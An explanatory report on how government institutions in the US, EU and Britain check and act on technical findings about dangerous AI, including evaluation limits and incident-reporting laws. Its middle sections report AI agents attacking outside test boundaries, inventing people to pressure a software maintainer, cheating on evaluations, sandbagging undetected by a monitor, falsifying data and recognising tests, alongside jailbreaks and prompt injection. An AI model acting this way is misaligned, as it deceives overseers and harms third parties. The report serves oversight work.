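# How government institutions handle technical assessments that an AI system may be dangerous

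## The institutions involved and their separate tasks

A technical assessment of an AI system is a reasoned judgement of how dangerous the system is and how sure the assessor is. It builds on technical findings, which are the results of tests, incidents or investigations before anyone interprets them. Governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain get such assessments from AI companies, outside researchers and their own testing centres. An assessment takes effect only after someone checks it, finds a legal power that fits the facts and chooses a response. Different people usually do these jobs under different rules.

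### Basic terms

Much of the concern is about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because a better one comes out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build frontier models.

A model by itself only produces output, such as text. An AI agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An agent with the right tools can break into a computer itself, whereas a chatbot can only explain to a person how to do it.

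Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch accounts for signs of misuse and limit what an agent can access. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests.

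How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on uplift, the help a system gives to a harmful act beyond what is available without it. A model that only repeats what is in library books gives very little uplift. Government testers are still working out how to measure it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

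### Four tasks

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in a newly released model, and the jailbroken model writes working code for attacking common office software. A government that learns of this has four tasks.

Investigators ask what happened and what the system can do. They write a test report or an incident report that records which version of the model the researcher used, what the prompts were, how many attempts failed, and what the code did when someone ran it. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, produces such reports. NIST, its parent institute, lists an April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download).

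Independent validators check whether the finding is true. They did not produce the finding and do not gain from the answer. They repeat the test or review the logs, then report that they confirmed the result, could not reproduce it, or could support only a narrower claim. For example, they may find that the jailbreak works but the resulting code runs only on software that nobody has updated in years. The developer's engineers may understand the model best, but they are not independent because they have a stake in the answer.

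Lawyers ask whether any legal power covers the facts. Their work leads to an order, a licence requirement, a criminal charge, a lawsuit, or advice that no power applies. A finding can be true and alarming even though no statute covers it, and a company can plainly break the law without endangering anyone, for instance by missing a reporting deadline. The proof required also depends on the power. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an agency can often act on much less.

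Someone with political authority then has to decide how to respond to the assessed risk, weighing costs, law and values as well. This is called risk management. The resulting policy decision might be a private request to the developer, a public warning, a restriction on named models (the US government imposed one in June 2026 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5) or no action at all.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. In the example, the report could be accurate, another team could confirm it, and government lawyers could find a suitable legal power. A minister could still reasonably leave the model on the market because security teams use the same skill to find and fix flaws.

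### Risk assessment and risk management

Regulators would call the investigating and validating here risk assessment, as opposed to risk management. The usual source for the distinction is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report about toxic chemicals known in the field as the Red Book. The Council carries out studies for the US National Academies, private bodies that advise the federal government. Congress requested the report after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances. Among other things, it wanted to know whether to take the scientific work away from the agencies that write the rules.

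The committee defined risk assessment as using the available facts to describe the health effects of exposure to a hazard. It defined risk management as weighing policy alternatives and choosing one, using the assessment together with engineering, social, economic and political considerations. This choice requires value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and how much it is reasonable to spend on control.

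An assessment has up to four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance causes a given harm. Dose-response assessment relates the dose to the probability of harm. Exposure assessment estimates how many people are exposed to the substance and at what doses. Risk characterization combines the results into an overall estimate of the risk, with its uncertainties.

The committee mostly had cancer in mind, but some of its approach carries over to AI. Showing that a jailbroken model can write attack code is hazard identification. Counting the people who can reach the model and checking which safeguards restrict them is a kind of exposure assessment. Dose-response assessment is harder to apply, because nobody has a settled curve that links a score on a hacking test to a number of successful attacks. A report of a jailbreak may therefore amount to little more than hazard identification.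 The committee accepted that an assessment might stop there if an agency chose to act without further analysis, for policy reasons or because a statute required it.

The National Research Council committee wanted to keep assessment and management distinct to protect credibility. If people see that the economic or political effects of a ban have influenced the science, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision based on it loses legitimacy. The committee added that the mere perception of such influence can do this damage. Officials have a motive to ask for an alarming assessment if they want to restrict a product, or a mild one if they want to avoid a fight.

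The Red Book recommends against giving the two jobs to separate organisations, though readers often take it to recommend this. The committee compared arrangements at four federal agencies and found no clear advantage in any of them. It considered missing data the basic problem, and moving the scientists elsewhere would not supply the data. The committee also thought the move would slow the scientists' reports and cut them off from the people who had to use them. It preferred procedural protections. Agencies should write the assessment down, stating its assumptions and uncertainties, and independent scientists should review it before the agency announces what it intends to do, except in emergencies. Reviewers should also be able to look at decisions not to regulate.

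The committee also did not think that assessment could be free of policy. Regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but even the largest animal study on record, with 24,000 animals, was designed only to measure the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1 percent. To estimate smaller risks, assessors have to extrapolate. Several mathematical curves fit the animal data reasonably well but give different estimates at the low doses people encounter, so someone has to choose one. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to make them in advance, in general guidelines, so that nobody could choose an assumption to suit a particular case.

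Thirteen years later, another Council committee took this point further in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), which argued that values enter well before anyone extrapolates, when analysts decide what to measure. Its example was coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much safer in accidental deaths per ton of coal but marginally more dangerous in accidental deaths per employee. Someone planning the national coal supply might reasonably care about deaths per ton, and a union leader about deaths per worker. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who reports only one favors one of these concerns, perhaps without noticing.

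AI testers face the same kind of choice. They can report how often a jailbreak succeeds per attempt, or whether an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. They can measure uplift to novices or to experts. A model may look safe on one of these measures and dangerous on another, and testers cannot settle which result to report first by collecting more data.

The 1996 committee also thought that assessors could thoroughly answer the wrong question. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, billions of dollars went into studying whether a nuclear waste repository would leak. Many opponents instead asked whether the country needed a permanent repository yet, and why it should go in a region with no nuclear power plants. According to the National Academies volume, the remedy is to involve officials, scientists and the people affected from the start, when they can still influence what gets studied. Even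 then, "science alone can never be an adequate basis for a risk decision", since analysis cannot determine whether a 30 percent lifetime cancer risk to one person is worse than a 15 percent risk to two.

This departs less from the 1983 position than it may seem. The 1996 committee objected to a rigid distinction but still found the distinction useful for protecting scientific work from political pressure. D. Warner North, who had served on the Red Book committee, had already made a similar argument. A National Academies workshop summary records North's view that the committee wanted a conceptual distinction and that practice had arguably gone too far towards separation. The objection is right about measurement, but it does not refute the credibility argument for separation. A minister can properly tell testers which decision is coming and which options are open, so that they measure something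 relevant, but should not tell them what to find.

### The bodies that do this work for AI

Few of the bodies below do only one of the four tasks. In the United States:

- CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and can require a company to obtain a licence.
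- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director advise the president on technology and cyber security.
- The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president.
- The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general investigate companies and bring cases.
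- Courts rule on those cases and on challenges to government orders.
- Congress writes the statutes, funds the agencies and questions officials.

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (NIST, 2024). It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its role is still largely cooperative. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. Under agreements from May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft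 and xAI, it can evaluate models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Executive Order 14409 adds a classified threshold of cyber capability, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The European Union has a dedicated statute, the AI Act, and most of the work on frontier models falls to one institution:

- The AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, requests documents from developers and can evaluate models.
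- A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model.
- The Commission itself can fine developers and can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- National market surveillance authorities police AI products in each member state.
- The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's decisions.

Britain has no general AI statute, and its testers have no power to block a release:

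- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests frontier models from inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises on defence.
- Regulators such as Ofcom and the data protection authority apply existing laws within their own fields.
- Ministers decide on policy and propose legislation to Parliament.
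- Courts hear prosecutions, civil claims and challenges to what ministers and regulators do.

CAISI, one of the testers, gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### No fixed route

No country has a single fixed procedure for getting from a finding to a decision. The EU comes closest because the AI Act makes the same institution responsible for evaluation and enforcement for general-purpose models. Even there, a case can start from a company's own notice, an alert from the scientific panel or a newspaper story. In Britain, no statute specifies what ministers should do with UK AISI's results.

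The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from around 2025, calls for a law making the head of an enlarged CAISI the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with a direct channel for urgent warnings. It also recommends that the White House review whether existing emergency powers would cover an AI threat. In October 2026 the administration was planning a less formal change, moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move would put assessors closer to the people who manage the risk, which could make their work more useful but also make them easier to pressure.

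Governments also skip steps, and validation is easy to skip. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their own boards, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. The government conducts none of these checks. Two weeks later Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the group was still considering how officials could verify the companies' safety claims for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

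At other times, institutions act before an assessment has been checked. The Red Book committee allowed this in emergencies, when an agency could suspend a pesticide and have independent scientists review the assessment later. Companies also sometimes act before tests settle whether a model is dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because tests could not rule out that the model might help a novice make a biological weapon.

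## What a technical finding can and cannot show

A government can receive an accurate technical finding and still not know whether the system is dangerous. The government also needs to know what kind of finding it has, what else must be true before anyone is harmed, and how often tests of that kind give misleading results.

### Four kinds of finding

A finding of dangerous capability shows that a system can do something harmful, at least under the conditions of the test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that OpenAI released in September, describes one such finding. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and some standard tools, and asked it to break into the browser. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and produced a working attack. The experts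 then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

A finding of harmful tendency describes what a system does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. According to the OpenAI card, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked simulated open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent), sometimes inventing identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent). Because the rate depended on the wording of the instructions, neither figure means much without them.

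A finding that a safeguard fails shows that users can get past it, but not what the model can do once they have. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed this, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Its finding therefore holds for the version it tested but does not show whether the released version was still vulnerable. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks on average, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported, so the jailbreak exposed considerable hacking ability.

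An incident is something that has already happened outside a simulation. On 28 July 2026 UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

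An incident shows that something can happen, but it is a poor guide to how often it will. In the July incident, the testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with that access. UK AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

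A model's capability to cause harm can rise while its tendency to do so falls, though people often confuse the two. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an example. Anthropic considered this model the best aligned it had released, meaning the most likely to act as its developers intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. The model took bad actions less often, but because it was more capable, each one could do more damage.

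### From a finding to a danger

The argument from a finding to the conclusion that a system is dangerous needs four premises:

1. The system can do the harmful thing.
2. People, or the system itself, can bring it about in real conditions.
3. The system adds uplift.
4. Serious harm is likely enough to matter.

Even capability, which looks like the easiest premise to establish, can be hard to infer from a test, because a high score can come from something other than skill. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that turn known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had described and instead used a different published flaw in the same software, recalled from its training data. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score, so it built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.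 Astra still far outperformed its predecessor.

Models also cheat in evaluations. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the scoring software. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI reads through transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, so that it does not mistake successful cheating for skill. This takes time and does not always make the result reliable. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation.

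A headline about what an AI system can do may leave out the limits of that ability. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place), but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system. The tests were set up differently. OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet. Both results can be right, but "Astra can hack well-protected systems" is too imprecise a summary of either.

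The harmful act also has to be possible outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes serious harm caused by malicious people using the model from harm caused by the model's own unauthorised actions. A criminal needs access to the model, a way past its safeguards and a target that the attack works on. UK AISI tests models' hacking ability partly on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An attack on a range starts after the intruder has got into the network, and the ranges lack some normal security features, so a model that completes one might still fail against a company that actively defends its network.

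Safeguards make misuse harder but do not rule it out. UK AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they examined in their first two years, although universal jailbreaks took them longer to find over time, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. When the danger comes from the model itself, the obstacles to harm are the limits on its permissions and tools, and whoever is monitoring it. The public cannot buy Mythos 5 in the configuration that UK AISI tested in July.

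Uplift is harder to measure because it needs a comparison, most directly through a controlled trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found such a trial only at Anthropic. The trial is good evidence about writing plans but much weaker evidence about whether a novice could carry one out in a laboratory, and groups this small can detect only large effects.

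Developers more often rely on question sets and infer uplift from the scores. OpenAI classed Astra as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, because it met the company's thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI called this precautionary and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change its classification. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessment, also calls for more tests with human participants. Sometimes comparing a model with existing tools is enough. In a DNA design task, Astra beat a free program called Ledidi only 11 percent of the time, so a person with Ledidi would have gained little from Astra on that task.

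When an agent attacks someone without any malicious user, the comparison is simpler, because there would have been no attack without the agent.

The last premise, that serious harm is likely enough to matter, goes furthest beyond the test data. It depends on how many people would try, how well defenders would respond and how much harm a successful attempt would do. OpenAI's planning scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions, but they describe only severity, not probability. People can also read the same facts differently, as the July incident shows. Nobody came to harm, which is reassuring, but UK AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low",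 citing uncertainty after the recent incidents in hacking tests. A government cannot calculate much from these labels, but the increase is informative.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability, and poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound, since better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the measured capability of agents, and that hacking success rises when a model can use more tokens, the small units of text it reads and writes. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises UK AISI results in which better tools also consistently helped. A model's failure in a test therefore shows only that it failed with the tools and computing budget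 it was given, and a determined attacker may have more of both.

A less obvious problem is that refusals make test scores hard to interpret. In a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, Astra scored 63 percent, well below the expert mark of 80 percent, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The model's true ability lies somewhere between, so whether it passes the mark depends on the scoring rule. OpenAI's rule is sensible for a company that wants to avoid underestimating a danger, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores are probably artefacts of this adjustment. OpenAI itself attributes them mostly to safety training. A cleaner method is to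 test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and OpenAI did this for some of its more advanced biology tests.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately answered wrong. Because Astra was following instructions, the result shows only that it can hide sandbagging. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged without being told to.

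### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report by more than a hundred experts, notes that some models can now tell the difference and change their behaviour accordingly.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested Astra for OpenAI. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41 percent of samples at one high effort setting and 51 percent at the maximum. Because of this and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

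OpenAI partly addressed the problem of models recognising tests by having Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step of 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a contrived scenario provides, but it cannot rule out that a model suspected a test without writing it down. Anthropic reports such unwritten awareness in Mythos 5.

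*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, also on LessWrong, argues that Astra's good scores fit a pattern of training away specific failures without fixing the cause, partly because milder flags were almost as common as before. OpenAI reported milder flags on 13.6 percent of tasks, against 19.5 percent before, which does not fit that argument well. The suspicion is still reasonable. OpenAI wrote several of the tests after training ended, and these address the suspicion better than older tests do.

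Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model may attack a simulated company because it has correctly worked out that the company does not exist. UK AISI accepted that this would make its Astra results notably weaker evidence about real behaviour. But a model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation can still do real damage, because models sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude was told in the test set-up that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

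### Benchmarks that do not match real use

OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Test results can be better or worse than real-world performance. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, so error rates on those tests are far higher than ordinary users would see. Cyber ranges with missing defences make hacking look easier than it is.

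Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100 percent in part of UK AISI's hacking evaluation, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so that part can no longer show how much better the next model is. Other benchmarks turn out to measure the wrong thing. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick those that would bind to a target. Some unfinished versions of the model had inferred that each group had only one right answer, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

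### What a positive result means

Even a well-designed test gives some false alarms, and when the flaw is rare these can outnumber the real detections. Suppose that 5 percent of models have a certain serious flaw. A test catches the flaw 80 percent of the time, and it gives a false alarm for 10 percent of the models without it. For 1,000 models, the results would on average be:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
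|---|---|---|---|
| Has the flaw | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have the flaw | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 models with a positive result, 40 have the flaw, which is about 30 percent. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(flaw | positive) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A positive result raises the probability that the model has a flaw from 5 percent to 30 percent, which may well justify a temporary precaution. An official who hears that the test catches 80 percent of flaws may wrongly assume that the probability is now 80 percent. A negative result lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent.

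Reducing false alarms would help more than making the test more sensitive. If the test caught every flaw but still had a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a positive result would mean a 34 percent chance that the system has a flaw. If it still caught 80 percent of flaws but had a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the chance would be 81 percent. This is one reason to run a second test, as long as it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

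The probability that a model has the flaw before testing matters just as much, and nobody can look it up for a new kind of model. If 20 percent of models had the flaw, a positive result on the original test would mean a 67 percent chance that the model has it. Two competent assessors who agree about the test can therefore disagree about the danger. When the behavior being sought is very rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections, as in OpenAI's monitoring. Its most serious flag is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and outside artificial exercises, every such flag so far has been a false alarm.

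### What a run of clean results means

Suppose instead that testers try 1,000 times to break a safeguard and it holds every time. The chance of a break on any one attempt could still be above zero. Call it p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the safeguard holds 1,000 times in a row is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If testers try 1,000 times to elicit a dangerous behavior and never see it, the 95 percent upper bound on its true rate is about 0.3 percent per attempt. If the true rate were higher, testers would see no instances in 1,000 attempts less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

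Even a 0.3 percent success rate would give an attacker who made 1,000 attempts a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once, and a popular service could face far more attempts than that.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested. In Apollo's data-labelling task, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that bad data would do, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.015 percent. With the ordinary instructions, the observed rate was 0.17 percent, about eleven times that bound. OpenAI makes a similar point about a test in which Astra never attacked two planted decoy services, noting that this does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

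The assumption of independence, that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next, is the weakest part when the attacker is human. Real attackers read the refusal, change their approach and try again, and they share what works. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, an attempt's chance of success may rise from tiny to almost certain until the developer blocks the jailbreak. The testers' attempts may not be independent either. A thousand rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt than to a thousand. In six hours of work on GPT-5.5, experts found what a long list of stock prompts might have missed.

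Some evaluations now account for repeated attempts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt, up to a set number. The security company Gray Swan also counts repeated attempts when it tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5 percent against Astra and 27 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

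## How a finding reaches a government

Reporting means passing a technical finding to officials who can check it or act on it. Most findings about frontier models start inside the companies that build them, because those companies run the most tests and hold the logs. Governments hear of them through four channels:

- access by agreement, in which a developer lets government testers examine a model
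- incident reports that a law requires
- formal alerts from experts whom a government has appointed
- private tips, from whistleblowers, victims or the companies themselves

### Access by agreement

CAISI made its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Those three companies joined in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. NIST announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

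Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so refusals are less likely to hide what the models can do. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

This kind of access lets officials produce the finding themselves instead of relying on a company's summary. But the agreements are voluntary and mainly cover how a model performs in tests. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing but no duty to report incidents. If an agent escapes from a developer's own test, CAISI will not learn of it by evaluating the same model later.

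The companies' own promises fill this gap to different degrees. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records that OpenAI described formal response plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for escalation. It found no published Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

### Incident reports required by law

The main American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law may cover few companies, since OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

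A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
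- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. Therefore, only the deception category can cover a warning sign that appears before anyone is harmed.

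If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

The initial report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report is exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass it to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. From 2027 the emergency office must produce an anonymised annual summary. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies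 only to these large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. The 24-hour rule is the same as California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, and the office must protect confidential submissions from unauthorised access.

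An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a wider trigger. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

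- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets firmer deadlines. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta would still be legally required to report incidents involving any model that qualifies, but not on the code's timetable. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to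 keep what they receive confidential.

The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws but has not yet succeeded. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws. Neither measure is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

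A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further and bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released a summary of a revised version that would preserve more protective state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full revised text was not yet public. For now, California's duty remains in force.

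### Alerts from appointed experts

The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the provider, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. Under the implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex, the panel must approve an alert by at least a simple majority and sends it, with its evidence, through a secure interface.

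An alert requires only suspicion. This low standard of evidence is suitable because an alert does not determine what the Commission does next. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may request documents, evaluate the model, use its other powers over providers or take no action. It does not have to wait for an alert, because the AI Office can request information on its own initiative. The office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

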